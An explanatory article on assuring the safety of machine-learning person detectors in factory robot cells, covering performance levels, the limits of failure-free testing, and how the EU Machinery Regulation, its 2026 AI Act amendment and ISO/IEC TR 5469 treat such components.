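# Safety assurance of machine-learning components in factory machinery: testing, edge cases and certification evidence

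## Machine safety and machine learning: the concepts needed

Machine safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep machinery from injuring the people who work at it or walk past it. Its established methods assume that engineers first write down what a control system has to do and then build the system to match. In machine learning (ML), a training procedure adjusts a program's parameters until its outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody writes the rules that result. Factories use such programs to find people in camera images, recognise a failing bearing by its vibration and steer robot arms. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that a machine containing such a program is safe enough to put into use.

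### The parts of a production cell

One example is a small production cell in which a robot arm takes metal blanks from a tray and feeds them to a drilling machine. A worker refills the tray about every five minutes. A computer runs a neural network to find people in images from an overhead camera, and a controller can cut power to the robot's motors.

Engineers call equipment like this a cyber-physical production system, meaning that networked software senses and controls its physical processes. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), in a completed project on assessing the risks of such systems, lists complexity, mixed components, autonomy and reconfigurability as typical traits. The project's demonstrator, a simulated smart factory, showed the limits of traditional risk assessment where risks change during operation. Reconfigurability is the difficult trait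 here. If someone moves the tray to the other side of the robot in March, the worker walks a new path, and the risk assessment from January no longer describes the cell.

The neural network is the cell's ML component, the part of the software whose input-output behaviour engineers fitted to data. The code around it (the camera driver and the routine that compares the worker's position with the robot's) is ordinary software.

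A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. An example is stopping a robot when a person comes within its reach. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, describes every such function as a chain in which a sensor detects, logic processes and an actuator switches. The network is only one link between the camera lens and the switch that cuts the motor current. The function's definition must also include requirements unrelated to images, such as the response time, the behaviour when the power fails and the conditions for restarting. The function must also suit the hazard. A light curtain, which stops a machine when something interrupts its beams, does not protect against flying debris.

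A safety component is a physical or digital part whose purpose is to fulfil a safety function. A light curtain is one, and so is person-detection software if its maker supplies it for that purpose.

### Three roles for a learned component

How much anyone has to prove about a network depends mostly on its role in the machine.

In the most demanding role, the ML component performs the safety function. For example, a robot runs at full speed as long as the component detects nobody nearby, and if the component misses a worker, nothing else stops the arm. Beckers (2025) gives object detection from image data, including detecting people in danger zones, as a particularly relevant example in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article on AI in machine protection for the German accident insurers' journal.

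An ML component may instead control a machine that a separate system keeps safe. Suppose the network plans the arm's path and a conventional light curtain stops the arm whenever anyone steps in. A bad path then results in a dropped blank. Proof of safety now depends on the light curtain, and on showing that it protects people from every movement the learned planner could command, including absurd ones.

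A machine-learning component may serve only quality or maintenance, for example by inspecting drilled holes or predicting when a bearing will wear out. Its errors then cost money. But its role can change without any change to its code. If the plant's managers inspect a robot's brake less often because a model monitors the brake's vibration, a fault the model misses raises the risk of injury, so the model now has a safety role.

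The scope statement of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, makes a similar division. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you* (2023) reproduces the statement, which covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. For the third, Beckers gives the example of a chatbot that writes part of the program code. The product is then classical software, but functional-safety standards call for qualified tools and a controlled development process, and a chatbot does not easily meet either requirement.

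German test bodies also certify "assistance functions", which help an operator avoid mistakes but formally contribute nothing to the required risk reduction, so a manufacturer may add one only where the existing safeguards already suffice. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) mentions safety-zone monitoring at circular saws, guided vehicles and autonomous construction vehicles as potential safety-critical uses of AI. Some of these already run as assistance functions and could later qualify as safety functions. Beckers recommends the assistance route as a way to benefit from AI now, without the rigorous proof that a safety function needs. The recommendation is sensible, but, as he partly acknowledges, what people hear about AI shapes what they expect of it, and a worker who trusts a warning that nearly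 always comes may stop watching for danger.

The technology used in a control system does not determine its safety role. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points out that hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box and covers only what happens when it behaves incorrectly. Legal duties depend partly on the same distinction.

### Risk assessment and performance levels

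Risk assessment of machinery follows ISO 12100, the general international standard. The current edition dates from 2010, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft successor that is open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

The designer first defines the machine's limits: the space it needs, its service life, its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker defeating a safeguard to save time. The designer then looks for hazards across the machine's whole life. Setting up, cleaning and clearing faults need particular attention because people reach inside the machine. For each hazard, the designer estimates the risk from the severity of the harm and its probability, which depends on how long people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is and whether a person could get out of the way in time. These steps assume that the machine has no protective measures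 yet.

If the risk is too high, the designer applies remedies in a fixed order. The first is to change the design itself, for example by using a weaker motor, the second is to add safeguards, and the last is to provide warnings and instructions. Warnings and instructions can replace technical protection only in exceptional cases. After each measure, the designer repeats the risk assessment to check whether the measure created a new hazard. A person-detecting camera is a safeguard, so the designer considers it only at the second step and may not need it if the machine can use a slower arm.

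ISO 13849-1 applies when a safeguard depends on a control system. It grades how reliably the system performs a safety function on a scale of performance levels (PL) from a to e. To find the level a function needs, the designer uses a decision tree called the risk graph to assess whether the likely injury is irreversible, whether exposure is frequent (more than once every 15 minutes) or long (more than a twentieth of operating time), and whether the person can realistically avoid the harm.

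In the example cell, the arm can break bones that may not heal fully, and the worker comes every five minutes. If the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to dodge it, the graph leads to PL d. If the arm is too fast to dodge, the graph leads to PL e, the level Hauke and colleagues derive for a paper-cutting guillotine, where the operator's hands go under the knife in every cycle. If the worker came only once a shift and could dodge the arm, PL c would be enough. According to Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, robots that share space with people commonly need PL d.

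Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The right-hand column converts the upper limit into years of continuous running at 8,760 hours a year.

| Performance level | PFH_D (per hour) | Upper limit as one dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
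| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

PFH_D values add up along the chain. If the camera electronics contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷, the computer 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the power switches 1 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷. This is within PL d and leaves just under 4 × 10⁻⁷ for everything else.

Besides a good PFH_D, a performance level requires a suitable architecture (at some levels a second channel that still works when the first fails), self-diagnosis, protection against a single cause disabling both channels, and disciplined software development. Thumm and colleagues call the PFH_D bound for their own camera system "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, since the system has a single channel and no redundant hardware. The testing company TÜV Rheinland notes that designers may use AI in safety-related controls, but that the current 2023 edition of the standard contains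 no additional requirements specific to AI.

### Random failures, systematic errors and wrong answers

PFH_D measures random hardware failures, such as a relay contact welding shut or a solder joint cracking. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but the failure rate across a large population is fairly steady, and the usual calculations depend on this. For instance, a draft ISO technical report on calculating PFH_D uses models with constant failure rates, and its users have to check that this assumption fits their system.

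Systematic errors, by contrast, come from a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture or instructions, and only a change to one of these removes them. If a programmer types "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", every copy of the machine fails whenever the two values are equal. Conventional software has only systematic errors. Engineers therefore apply more rigorous development techniques as the required safety integrity level (SIL) rises, rather than trying to measure a failure rate for software, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains. In IEC 61508, the parent standard for functional safety across industries, SIL is the counterpart of the performance level.

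When a network misses a person, the failure resembles both a systematic failure and a random one. It looks systematic because the same network will normally give the same wrong answer for the same image. However, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and if engineers retrain the network on that image, other answers may change as well. On the factory floor, the misses occur irregularly, like relay failures. Beckers similarly describes AI systems as deterministic at their core, but says people experience them as unpredictable because tiny changes in conditions can flip an output.

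A little notation makes the difficulty plain. Let r(x) be the number of times per hour that input x turns up, and let e(x) be 1 if the network's answer to x is dangerously wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{dangerous wrong answers per hour} = \sum_x r(x)\,e(x).$$

Training fixes e, while r depends on the factory. If the company buys new work clothes the same colour as the floor, r changes and so does the failure rate, even though the software is unchanged. A relay also has operating conditions, but its manufacturer can state them as a temperature range and a number of switching cycles.

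Specialists disagree about what to do with this. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that an established standard addresses both random and systematic errors in hardware but only systematic ones in software, while ML models are stochastic by nature. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of TÜV Rheinland, draw the practical conclusion and give the model a share of the budget for random failures. Their illustration is a classifier that sorts objects into two classes by a single measured number. Each class has a normal distribution, the two distributions overlap, and wherever the designer puts the cut-off, some objects fall on the wrong side. If the classes are "person" and "no person", with low values for persons, mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of missing a person at cut-off z is

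$$P(\text{miss}) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{z-m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A higher z means fewer missed people and more needless stops. Braband and Schäbe label the example academic, because it takes the true distributions as known.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, starts from ISO 21448, an automotive standard for hazards that arise without a hardware fault or software bug. In the standard's terms, the network has an insufficiency, which is exposed by a triggering condition in the surroundings, such as a reflection or an odd posture. This describes the missed person better than either older category does, but it does not produce a number for the PFH_D sum. The Fraunhofer paper also cautions that any measured failure rate depends on a distribution of inputs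 that may be unknown. An engineer who follows Braband and Schäbe gets a number but has to justify the input distribution behind it.

### Nobody can write down what a person is

Conventional verification checks one requirement at a time. A light curtain, for example, might be required to switch off its output within 20 milliseconds when an object thicker than 30 millimetres interrupts a beam. An engineer can trace that requirement to a circuit and a few lines of code, then test it with a 30-millimetre rod and a clock.

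The condition "when a person is within reach" cannot be fully specified by listing cases. A person may be crouching, half hidden by a pallet, carrying a carton that covers the torso, or visible only as a forearm, and any written list will miss some cases. The concept of a person does not exist at the level of pixel values, and there are too many possible images to list. A greyscale picture of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms. The Fraunhofer paper borrows the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify.

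Training data partly take the place of the specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that the specification of each learned component is a set of training examples and will always be incomplete. Between the examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two known ones gets an answer between theirs. Some ML algorithms do not reliably behave that way. Labelling mistakes become mistakes in the specification, and accidental patterns in the data can become unwritten rules. For example, a system for telling bears from dogs turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence for bears.

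A designer can still require the system to locate a person to within 20 centimetres, or limit how often it may fail to do so, and can describe the conditions in which it must work. The National Academies also recommend specifying how many examples the data must contain and along which dimensions they must vary. For the example cell, those might be lighting, clothing, posture and how much of the body is in view. A separate team should specify and collect the verification data, so that the tests do not repeat the first team's oversights. However, no one can trace "person" to particular parts of the network and check them one at a time. Mathematical proofs exist for narrow properties, such as the output staying the same when pixel values shift by less than a set amount, but the methods do not scale to large networks. Assurance therefore depends mostly on testing.

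### How far failure-free testing reaches

Suppose that every trial carries the same unknown probability p of a dangerous failure, and that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

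After 300 trials without a failure, the exact upper limit on the failure probability is 0.00994, and the approximation gives 0.01. The exact formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson limit, the standard bound for a proportion. Thumm and colleagues use this limit for their camera system.

The same reasoning applies to operating hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/T. PL d requires a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, so T has to reach about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That takes roughly 340 years on one machine running day and night, and PL e takes ten times as long.

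These figures are too low if the model cannot have the whole PL d budget. If the hardware has already used 6 × 10⁻⁷ of it, as in the sum above, the model needs 7.5 million failure-free hours. Even with the whole budget, one failure during testing raises the requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours. Ninety-five per cent is also a modest confidence level, and at the 99.999% that Thumm and colleagues chose, the whole-budget requirement is 11.5 million failure-free hours. Retraining produces a different network, so the count restarts at zero unless somebody can show that the old evidence still applies. For SIL 4, the highest level in IEC 61508, Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 300 million failure-free hours, and they say that practical experience shows how hard such quantities are to accumulate.

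A manufacturer can finish testing sooner by running identical cells in parallel. A hundred cells would collect 3 million hours in three and a half years. Tests can also skip the hours when nobody comes near the robot. If a worker enters ten times an hour, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one missed entry in 10 million, and showing that takes 30 million entries without a miss. A rig that staged one entry every ten seconds would finish in about nine and a half years.

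But staged entries can violate both assumptions behind the bound, independence and representative use. Entries are not independent when the same six employees walk the same aisle all day, because a network that handles one such entry will very probably handle the next. Consecutive video frames are even less independent. In the tests by Thumm and colleagues, each window of 50 body poses shared 49 with its neighbour, so they reduced their effective sample size accordingly. Representative use means that the trials must contain the clothing, light and behaviour of the real factory in the same proportions. A million failure-free hours in a bright hall are weak evidence of how the network will perform in a dim one. The National Academies note that part of this assumption cannot be checked before release, because nobody can confirm that the novelties in a test set resemble the ones still to come.

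Testing alone therefore cannot support a claim of PL d for a network like the one in the cell, and manufacturers have to combine it with design measures. Suppose a manufacturer adds a laser scanner, which measures distances with a sweeping beam, and it catches 99 of every 100 people the network misses. Leaving hardware failures aside, the network can then be allowed to miss a person once in 10,000 hours. Showing that it meets this limit takes 30,000 hours without a miss, which ten cells can collect in about four months. However, this calculation depends on the 99% figure. Coolant mist could make the camera and the scanner fail together, and testing in dry air would not show this. The designer has to explain why the two will seldom fail at the same time as part of an assurance argument, a structured case that links the safety claim to its evidence and assumptions.

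## The EU Machinery Regulation and its 2026 amendment

The law determines whether a third party must examine such an argument before a machine goes on sale. In the European Union, that law changes on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Unlike the directive, which each member state had to turn into national law, the regulation applies directly and in the same words everywhere.

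The manufacturer still assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet the essential health and safety requirements (now in Annex III), and attaches the CE marking, which declares that the product conforms to EU law. A company that builds a robot cell for its own factory also counts as a manufacturer. Two main changes affect machine learning. The legal term "safety component" now includes software sold separately to perform a safety function, and some ML systems now have their own risk category.

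The start date applies to each individual item. A camera that its maker supplied to a dealer in December 2026 may still reach a customer in March 2027, but one that leaves the factory in February 2027 must meet the new rules. Type-examination certificates issued under the directive stay valid until they expire, but a product subject to new requirements on AI or cybersecurity needs a supplementary certificate for them, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

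### Annex I: who checks the product

Manufacturers of most machines assess them alone. Annex I lists the exceptions, in two parts.

The manufacturer of anything listed in Part A must involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. Four of the six entries are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered fixing tools. Point 5 covers safety components that perform their safety function through "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Point 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, where those systems have not been put on the market separately.

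The outside assessment under point 6 covers only the embedded system. The notified bodies confirmed this in a joint recommendation, part of the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). In the example cell, the notified body would examine the person detector but not the drilling machine. If the cell's manufacturer buys an already certified camera, installing it does not by itself require another outside assessment, but the manufacturer still has to assess how the camera and the robot work together.

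Part B has 19 entries, including circular saws, metal presses, "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons" (point 15) and logic units for safety functions (point 17). Manufacturers of these products may do without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that are specific to the product category and cover every relevant requirement in Annex III. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to conform.

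That condition is hard to meet at present. According to the Commission's minutes, about 670 existing machinery standards are under review. The Commission intends to cite them again, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, including those on AI safety. A manufacturer could therefore comply fully with an older standard and still need a notified body.

ML is listed in Part A, which the regulation reserves for products that present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition. Two of the possible conditions fit ML well: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty in risk assessment methods for new technologies. Both may be temporary, and the Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B.

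### Annex III: duties for machines that learn or act on their own

Annex III applies regardless of who assesses the machine. For machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy, the risk assessment must cover hazards that may arise later from the "intended evolution" of that behaviour, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them at the time of sale. A recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles) extends this to planned software updates. If the cell's manufacturer plans to release a retrained person detector every six months, the risk assessment before the first sale must cover errors a retrained detector might make.

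Section 1.2.1, on control systems, is more detailed. The manufacturer has to set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this holds during a learning phase as well. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic have extra duties:

- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
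- People must be able to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.
- Software that performs safety functions must allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year, solely so that an authority can check conformity after a reasoned request.

All control systems, whether or not they use machine learning, must keep a separate log, going back five years, of interventions and of safety software versions loaded after the sale. Under the ergonomic requirements, machines with self-evolving behaviour should, where relevant, tell operators in a comprehensible way what they are about to do and why.

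The extra duties for control systems apply more widely than Annex I because they are not limited to safety functions. A planner that keeps learning robot paths behind a conventional light curtain does not need assessment by a notified body under points 5 and 6, but it must still keep the robot within its movement space.

Annex III contains no minimum detection rate and no requirement on the amount or quality of training data. An engineer can check a limit on movement space with a fence or a position monitor, but the regulation leaves it to the risk assessment and technical standards to determine how often a camera may fail to detect a person.

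The Regulation is also weak on retraining by the customer. A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment, but the definition is narrow. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require new protective measures: either guards or protective devices that require altering the existing safety control system, or measures for stability or mechanical strength. If a plant's engineers retrain the person detector on their own images and it becomes worse at recognising people who crouch, the risk has increased. But if the remedy is to retrain it again, with no new guard or device, the change does not clearly fit the definition. Much then depends on whether the original manufacturer prevented such retraining, as section 1.2.1 requires.

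### What counts as "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, the term that determines which products fall under points 5 and 6. The network in the example cell is a frozen model, meaning that it learned from images on its developer's computers and has not changed since.

Wolny and colleagues, who work at BAuA, a Fraunhofer institute and Germany's Federal Network Agency, read "self-evolving" as covering only systems that continue to develop or learn once they are on the market or in use, which excludes frozen models. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" supports this reading. So does recital 55, which exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on outside assessment, and a frozen network is incapable of learning. The word "self-evolving" would also be redundant if it covered every trained model, because the phrase "using machine learning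 approaches" comes straight after it.

The Danish Technological Institute, which carries out these examinations, takes the opposite view. The working definition in its *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* covers any software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. The institute acknowledges that no official definition exists and bases its own on the European Union's reasons for putting these systems in Annex I. Recital 54 lists data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network depends on data and is as opaque as one that is still learning.

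The wide reading has more support in the text than the institute mentions. Recital 55 exempts software that is both incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Nobody programmed the rule by which a neural network recognises a person, so a frozen network meets the first condition but arguably not the second. Section 1.2.1 also makes the narrow reading less plausible. It prohibits a machine from changing its own rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and a manufacturer would struggle to prove that a safety function that keeps rewriting itself will never do so. The narrow reading would therefore limit points 5 and 6 to products that almost nobody is likely to sell.

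The narrow reading probably fits the wording better, while the wide one fits its purpose. A frozen network still presents all the difficulties with assurance (there is no written specification of a person, and millions of failure-free hours must be collected). The Danish institute sells these examinations, so a wide definition brings it customers. But Wolny and colleagues do not treat frozen models as harmless either. They recommend a structured safety argument for safety-critical AI in machinery, with no exception for models that have stopped learning.

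### One camera under both readings

Take an overhead camera with a frozen network, which its maker sells as a separate product for stopping robots when people approach.

On the wide reading, the camera falls under point 5 of Part A, so from 20 January 2027 its maker will need a notified body to assess it. New standards would not change that unless the Commission moved the category out of Part A.

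If frozen models are not self-evolving, the camera falls under Part B instead of Part A, because it is a protective device designed to detect people. The maker may then assess it without a notified body only if harmonised standards for such devices cover everything relevant, including the learned part. Wolny and colleagues discuss a similar example and conclude that, without such a standard, outside assessment may still be necessary. For now, the maker therefore needs a notified body under either part.

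The two readings lead to different results when the same detector is not a separate product. The regulation defines a safety component as something "independently placed on the market". If the manufacturer of a robot cell writes its own person-detecting software and sells it only inside the cell, point 15 does not seem to apply to the software, and Part B does not list robot cells as such. The manufacturer can then approve its own detector under the narrow reading, but point 6 requires a notified body under the wide one.

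| Product | If frozen models are not self-evolving | If frozen models are self-evolving |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera sold separately, no complete harmonised standard | Notified body (Part B, point 15) | Notified body (Part A, point 5) |
| Frozen camera sold separately, complete standard exists and the maker applies it | Maker may assess it alone | Notified body |
| Frozen detector that a manufacturer builds into its own robot cell | Manufacturer assesses it alone | Notified body, for the detector only (Part A, point 6) |
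| Camera sold separately that keeps learning in use | Notified body | Notified body |

The third row matters most for safety. A robot cell's manufacturer may have less ML experience than a specialist camera maker, yet under the narrow reading it could skip the outside check that the specialist currently has to pass.

The dispute also affects Annex III, which also uses the term "self-evolving". If a frozen detector does not count as self-evolving, the duty to record its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year does not apply to it. After an accident, investigators might then have no record of what the detector reported.

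### The Commission's Guide has not settled it

The Commission publishes a Guide to each version of the machinery law, and manufacturers tend to follow it closely. An Editorial Group of national officials and other experts is writing the new Guide. Its work on AI has been slow. In November 2025 the subgroup on AI safety functions had 41 members, and the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) planned three drafting teams, each to deliver a text by 12 January 2026. By April they still had no agreed draft. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions", which had led the subgroup's leader to write a base proposal for comment. Two more meetings were to follow in June and July.

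According to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for CE marking, last updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission published four draft chapters of its own Guide on 19 October, and its expert group on machinery endorsed them on 5 November. They cover protection against corruption (here meaning tampering with software and data), seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The corruption chapter also explains the points in section 1.2.1 on outside influences and the software log, but not the rest of that section. In October, the Editorial Group reported that the draft on AI safety functions did not yet have full approval. The Commission still expected to publish the complete Guide in the fourth quarter of 2026.

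Ten weeks before the regulation was due to apply, no official text had resolved the question. The Guide will not resolve it legally when it is published, because it is non-binding, as the Commission confirmed at the April meeting. During a discussion of seat belts there, member states pointed out that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four manufacturers' associations, for construction machinery, machine tools, garden equipment and materials handling, asked for points 5 and 6 to be postponed until at least 24 months after the work on interpretation ends. They argued that uncertainty about the term would affect how manufacturers design safety software. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected in November 2025 that AI safety functions are high-risk for good reason and that a delay would only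 create more uncertainty. The associations dropped the request from their revised 2026 paper without giving a reason. Points 5 and 6 therefore take effect on schedule, although their meaning is still unsettled.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also bears on the camera. It sets rules for AI across all sectors. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires third-party assessment. Developers of high-risk systems have duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among others.

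Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections, which determine how these duties apply to a product. If the product falls under a Section A law, the AI Act's duties apply directly, in addition to that law's requirements. If it falls under a Section B law, nearly all of them apply only once the EU has written them into that law.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Little of the Act now applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery, apart from the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing and a group of final provisions.

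The Commission has to add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It will do this through delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block such an act within two months, a period they can extend by two more. The acts have to provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

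The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects these future rules. They will cover AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), which still applies only if the product needs third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, the frozen detector inside a manufacturer's own robot cell does not need it, so the new requirements apparently would not apply to the detector in 2028 either.

The amendment adds Article 20(10) to the Machinery Regulation. Until harmonised standards for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can follow those under the AI Act and benefit from a presumption of conformity with Annex III as regards high-risk AI. Manufacturers may find little to follow at first, since the legislators themselves cite the late preparation of AI Act standards as a reason for the amendment. The wording of Article 20(10) also does not seem to let a Part B manufacturer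 do without a notified body, because that requires standards specific to its category of product, and AI Act standards are written for AI in general.

The amendment also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Recital 7 leaves it to the provider to determine that purpose, and excludes systems that serve only user assistance, performance, convenience, automation or quality control unrelated to safety. But the definition keeps an alternative test, which includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. The brake-monitoring model that replaces some inspections is hard to classify because its provider will say, relying on the recital, that it has no safety purpose, yet its failure could injure someone, which suggests that it meets the alternative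 test. The amendment does not reconcile the two.

### Duplicate work or a gap in protection

Industry complained that one machine had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. A manufacturer of a robot cell with an AI camera would have had to follow the Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems and records, then differently worded AI Act articles on overlapping subjects. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the amendment's benefit as avoiding a separate conformity assessment of the component under the AI Act before the assessment of the complete machine. Paperwork is a heavy burden in this sector because about 98% of its companies are small or medium-sized. The manufacturers' associations have estimated that the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules cost more than one million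 euros for each platform architecture, but that figure cannot be applied directly to AI.

Even under the old arrangement, one organisation could have assessed a machine against both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act in a single procedure. In another joint recommendation, which the Commission's expert group endorsed in November 2025, the notified bodies for machinery set out how they would check the AI Act's requirements during their own examination, without becoming full notified bodies under that Act. The amendment therefore mainly removes the second set of requirements, and how much work this saves depends on how well the Commission fits the AI rules into Annex III.

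The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) sees a loss of protection for workers. Its article in Social Europe, *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but nobody can later establish whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that machinery now has no equivalent rules until August 2028. It says interim standards cannot replace those rules because a standard can explain a legal duty but not create one.

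The last point is right and shows the weakness of Article 20(10). Until the delegated acts apply, Annex III has no requirement on training data for an AI Act standard to satisfy. But the ETUC overstates its case in writing that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Section 1.2.1 has some, including the recording of safety-related decisions, which was missing from the forklift story. However, the record is for the authorities, so that section would give a union representative no right to it, and on the narrow reading no record would be required for a frozen braking model.

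Under the original timetable, the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products would have started on 2 August 2027. The amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for the Section A sectors too. If the Commission delivers on time, factory workers will therefore wait a year longer than under the old plan, but no longer than workers who use other regulated products. If it is late, Section A products will still come under the AI Act's duties on 2 August 2028, but nothing will change for machinery until a delegated act applies. The unions want a timetable with milestones before 2028 to reduce this risk, and this demand seems to be the strongest part of their case.

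The ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like the forklift brake. The adopted wording should still cover the brake, since it reacts to people and its purpose is to prevent injury. A manufacturer that marketed the same brake as driver assistance would have a better chance of arguing that it is not a safety component, at least under recital 7.

### The United States

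American federal law has no counterpart to Annex I and places the main duty on the employer who operates a machine. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to guard machines against hazards such as rotating parts and pinch points, and a general clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers recognised serious hazards that no specific rule addresses. Neither the guarding rules nor the clause treats learned software differently from other software. Manufacturers follow voluntary standards, partly because customers expect it and partly because injured workers may sue. The maker of the camera could sell it in Ohio without assessment by a notified body, and officials might not inspect it until after an accident.

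In the US, a 1988 OSHA rule allows a light curtain, a device that detects people, to start a mechanical press as soon as the operator's hands have left the danger zone, provided that an OSHA-recognised organisation validates the installation. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had come forward to validate installations and employers were not using the method. A requirement for outside assessment works only if there are enough assessors, and the Danish Technological Institute describes itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine self-evolving safety functions.

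## ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the draft TS 22440 on AI in safety functions

In its overview of technical standards, *AI at work* (2021) explains that the criteria for assessing safety functions in ordinary control systems come from ISO 13849 and from IEC 61508, to which ISO 12100 refers for questions about software. ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 both assume that somebody designed the system. The overview found little for AI. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI merely referred makers of safety-critical machines to classic safety functions such as light barriers.

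ISO and IEC filled part of the gap with a technical report, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### Where IEC 61508 stops helping

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, largely through tables of techniques that developers choose from according to the safety integrity level. An annex to TR 5469 assesses how well each of these techniques suits AI. Many apply as before, including black-box testing, fault tree analysis and version control. Coding rules still work for the parts that people write, such as software libraries. For the trained model, the annex rates several techniques "very difficult".

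IEC 61508, for example, lists tests that execute every statement and every branch of a program, because code that has never been run may contain undetected errors. A neural network's program is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, and nearly all of these operations run for every image. A single photograph of an empty floor can therefore bring statement coverage close to 100% without showing whether the network recognises people.

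Developers also cannot deal with one hazard at a time. The same network has to detect both crouching workers and workers half hidden by pallets, and extra training images for one group may make it worse at detecting the other. In conventional software, each case would get its own countermeasure and test.

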